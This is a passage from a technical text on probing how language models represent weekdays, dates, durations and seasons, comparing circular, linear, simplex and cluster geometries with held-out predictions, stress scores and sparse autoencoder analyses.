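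A researcher can fit a probe to each of the 360 cyclic orders of the weekdays and rank the calendar order by R². If the calendar order were unrelated to the activations, it would rank first with probability 1 in 360, or about 0.3%. Months have 11!/2, or nearly 20 million, cyclic orders, which is too many to test, so the researcher would compare the calendar order with a random sample of them.

This control needs a limit on the probe's dimensions. On a simplex, a probe that can use all six dimensions reaches an R² of 1 for every order, so the calendar order ties with the other 359. The same happens in the word-count example. If the probe can use only the two leading components of the class means, the tie breaks and the average R² over all orders is one third. On an exact circle, the calendar order has an R² of 1, and swapping two neighbouring days lowers it to 0.81.

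The control also detects when the days lie on a line. If they are evenly spaced along it, the calendar order has an R² of only 0.33. The order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday reaches 0.49, because it goes up the line through every other day and returns through the rest.

If the calendar order comes first, the dimensions the probe uses contain that order, but they may not contain most of what distinguishes the days.

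### Predicting a day the probe has never seen

Leaving a whole day out of training tests this more directly. Fit the circular probe on six days, then apply it to the seventh. On a true planar circle, the seventh day lies in the same plane as the other six, so it is a weighted combination of three of them:

x₇ = αx₁ + βx₂ + γx₃, with α + β + γ = 1.

The targets form a circle with the same spacing, so t₇ is the same combination of t₁, t₂ and t₃. The probe fits the six training days exactly, and a linear map with a constant preserves such combinations, so its prediction for the seventh day is αt₁ + βt₂ + γt₃ = t₇.

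Seven days form a regular simplex if each has its own axis, with day i at 1 on axis i and at 0 on the others. On a regular simplex, many probes fit the six training days exactly but give different predictions for the seventh. Minimum-norm least squares gives the probe with the smallest weights, leaving the intercept unpenalised.

1. The average training target is t̄ = (t₁ + … + t₆)/6. The seven targets add up to zero, so t̄ = −t₇/6.
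2. The average training activation x̄ has 1/6 on each of the first six axes and 0 on the seventh.
3. The smallest weights that fit the six days give axis i the weight tᵢ − t̄, and give the seventh axis a weight of 0, since no training activation used it.
4. These weights add up to zero, so they map x̄ to zero and the constant must be t̄.
5. At the seventh day, the only active axis has a weight of 0, so the prediction is the constant, −t₇/6.

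The probe places the missing day at a radius of 1/6, directly opposite its true position. Rotating, shifting or enlarging the simplex does not change this. The seventh corner lies directly above the centre of the other six, in a direction to which the probe gives no weight, so the probe maps the corner and that centre to the same point. With twelve months, the radius would be 1/11.

This method produces an angular error of 180° when the other six days carry no information about the seventh, so an error of that size doesn't mean that the model has reversed the week.

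Arrangements between a circle and a simplex give intermediate answers. If the spacing is the same all around the week, and the variances along the waves that go around once, twice and three times are λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, the predicted radius is

1 − 7 / [2(1 + λ₁/λ₂ + λ₁/λ₃)].

The radius is −1/6 when the variances are equal and approaches 1 as λ₂ and λ₃ shrink to zero. In the word-count example, the variances are 1.35, 0.54 and 0.30 and the radius is 0.56, so the missing day is in the right direction but only about halfway out. The angle alone would suggest a perfect circle, even though a quarter of the variance is in the second wave and 14% is in the third.

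This test can mislead in three ways. If the researcher first reduces the activations to principal components, those components must be computed from only the six training days, or information about the seventh will leak in. The derivation also assumes class means, and with thousands of individual sentences the regression gives less weight to noisy directions, so the prediction for a simplex may not be exactly −1/6. Finally, if the days lie on a line with Thursday in the middle, the probe also predicts −1/6 of its target, but it fits the six training days poorly, whereas it fits them perfectly on a simplex.

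Seven separate clusters around a perfect circle would also pass the test, so passing doesn't show that the circle is continuous. Gupta and colleagues found evidence for such separate states in Llama.

### Scoring lines, circles and clusters against one another

A circular probe tests for only one shape. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) scores several rival shapes on the same activations.

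1. Choose a shape and compute the distance d that it implies between every pair of labels. For dates on a line, this is the difference between them. For a circle, with the year scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is 2 sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ)), where δ is that difference. For clusters, it is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't.
2. Use multidimensional scaling to find points with those distances.
3. Fit a linear regression from the activations to those points, with a small penalty on large weights.
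4. On held-out examples, compare the distances D between the regression's outputs with the ideal distances d.

The final score is the stress,

S = Σ(D − d)² / Σd²,

where the sums run over all pairs of examples. For a circle, the first three steps produce a circular probe. What the method adds is a common scale for comparing it with other shapes.

The team tested seven shapes on questions that describe three people and ask, for example, who was the first to take a bus. They used the activation at the prompt's last token and the correct person's date or time. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B as −log S, where S is the stress, so higher is better. A value of 2.3 means a stress of about 10%, and 6.9 means about 0.1%.

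| Label | Line | Logarithmic line | Half circle | Circle | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the year | 1.85 | 1.23 | 2.15 | **2.27** | 0.46 |
| Time of day | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.96 | **1.21** | 0.89 |
| Event of the twentieth century | 1.81 | 1.74 | **1.99** | 1.71 | 0.58 |
| Duration | 1.87 | **2.94** | 2.10 | 1.87 | 1.16 |
| Season | 6.31 | 6.23 | 6.55 | 6.52 | **6.85** |
| Part of the day | 6.45 | 6.46 | 6.79 | 6.94 | **6.98** |
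| Warm or cold month | 6.31 | 6.31 | 6.31 | 0.00 | 6.31 |

Tiblias and colleagues conclude that dates form a circle, durations a logarithmic line and seasons clusters. These best-fitting shapes match intuition and were largely the same across models from three families. The best shape was clearest for durations, although the team warns that the durations in the prompts were themselves spaced logarithmically.

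Almost every shape fits the seasons nearly perfectly, for the reason given above for weekdays. Four tight clusters are affinely independent in three dimensions, so a linear map can send them to any four points. The one shape that fitted badly, with a score of 2.92, was a ring measured in whole steps. In that ring, neighbours are 1 apart and opposite seasons are 2 apart, and no four points in ordinary space have those distances. Using 500 resamplings of the data, the team found that clusters ranked significantly higher than the other shapes, but a difference in stress between 0.11% and 0.14% is weak evidence about geometry.

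With two classes, the method can't distinguish the shapes. The circle's score of 0 for warm and cold months is probably an artifact of the formula, which puts the labels 0 and 1 at the same point. Tiblias and colleagues recommend simpler probes for binary labels.

The low scores for clusters of dates are also hard to interpret. The team used three dimensions throughout, and at most four points can be equally far apart in three dimensions. A model with a separate, unrelated state for each of 365 dates would therefore also score badly on the cluster shape. Testing a simplex of weekdays would take six dimensions, but seven tight clusters can fit any shape possible in six dimensions. Holding out a day avoids this dilemma.

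The team shuffled the labels to check that the method doesn't create structure. The scores fell sharply for most tasks, but for time of day they fell only from 1.21 to 0.99 in Llama and from 1.04 to 0.98 in Qwen2.5 3B. The circle for time of day at this token is therefore barely better than the result from shuffled labels, although a clear circle appeared earlier in the prompt, where the time itself appears. Shuffling labels among individual examples also destroys the classes, so it doesn't test their order. To test the order, a researcher has to keep the classes intact and exchange their names, as in the comparison of cyclic orders.

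When the prompt asked about seasons instead of who came first, the dates in the plots gathered into separate groups. This grouping is better evidence of a change in shape than the ranking, because the labels changed from 365 dates to four seasons at the same time. In another experiment, the team added noise to the date's activation at the first layer. Noise in as few as two of the dimensions the method found reduced accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model evidently needs information in those dimensions, but noise would be just as damaging if the dates lay on a line within them.

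Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the method compares only the shapes a researcher proposes, and that the scores are often close. They suggest that a model may arrange the same concept in several valid ways, in which case no single shape should score clearly higher than the others.

### Looking for the shape without labels

All these tests start from labels, so agreement with a method that doesn't use labels is valuable. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle with such a method, which groups a sparse autoencoder's dictionary vectors by cosine similarity. Later evidence suggests that this method can miss many curved representations.

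Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways for an autoencoder to represent a curve or surface:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of dictionary vectors spans the whole shape, and the same vectors are active at every point on it.
- **Shattering:** each vector covers its own region, and vectors for different regions are rarely active together.
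- **Dilution:** many vectors with overlapping regions are active, and no small group accounts for the shape.

The first test used artificial data containing 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, embedded in 128 dimensions. The autoencoder captured the shapes best when it used about four vectors at a time. It fragmented them when it used fewer vectors and diluted them when it used more.

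They then trained autoencoders of five types on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and studied those that explained more than 85% of the variance. No type allocated a compact group of vectors to each shape. Reconstructing a shape took far more vectors than the shape has dimensions, which indicates dilution. With calendar years, some vectors responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so became active once every ten years.

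For weekdays, individual vectors responded to individual days. We would expect this if the days formed a simplex with an axis for each, but also if they lay on a circle that the autoencoder had divided into seven regions. A researcher can't distinguish these cases from a list of features labelled "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, and has to examine the vectors as a group. In the comparison by Bhalla and colleagues, projecting the original activations onto the space spanned by the group's vectors gave the clearest picture.

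Finding the group of vectors that together capture a shape is itself difficult. These vectors can be perpendicular to one another, and those that cover distant parts of the shape need not be similar, so cosine similarity can fail to connect them. The team compared five measures of whether two vectors belong together, using the three most relevant vectors for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). Cosine similarity didn't recover the three groups. Measuring how often one vector was active when another was active worked much better.

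So did a method borrowed from physics, the Ising model. It records each vector as on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and gives each combination a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each vector is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the remaining direct link between two vectors. A group that captures a shape has mostly positive links, while a shattered group has strongly negative links because activity in one region excludes activity in the others. When applied to a whole autoencoder without labels, this method found groups for colour, temperature, political bias and, unexpectedly, measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

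The comparison of the five measures used only nine vectors, so it is weak evidence for ranking them in general. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call recovery after training unreliable, because vectors that respond to several concepts make the links less clear. Finding a circle without labels strongly supports using a circular probe, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

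### Matching the test to the concept

The table pairs each type of concept with a probe and with the geometry that could most easily produce the same score.

| Concept type | Probe | Rival geometry | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered categories, such as languages | Softmax or nearest class mean | A few shared axes, or noise that resembles a simplex | Distances and rank of class means from split data; random groupings |
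| Cycle with few values, such as weekdays | Regression on sine and cosine | Simplex or line | Prediction of a held-out day; all 360 cyclic orders in two components |
| Continuous cycle, such as time within the week | Regression on sine and cosine | Separate states around a circle | Text that names intermediate times, as used by Engels and colleagues; sensitivity at and between the states, as measured by Gupta and colleagues |
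| Ordered quantity, such as a date or count | Linear regression, then Modell's Manifold Probe | Curve, or separate directions for regions or periods | Number of independently readable functions; held-out blocks of values |
| Several scales, such as valence and arousal | One regression per scale | A shape supplied by the ratings | Components found without ratings; held-out concepts |
| Two-class label, such as truth | Logistic regression or mean difference | Correlated feature, or a second axis that reverses between conditions | Cross-condition generalisation; separate probes after removing the mean difference |
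| Logical combination, such as XOR | Logistic regression | Two features with a slight interaction | Cross-condition generalisation; removal of the interaction alone while the model runs |
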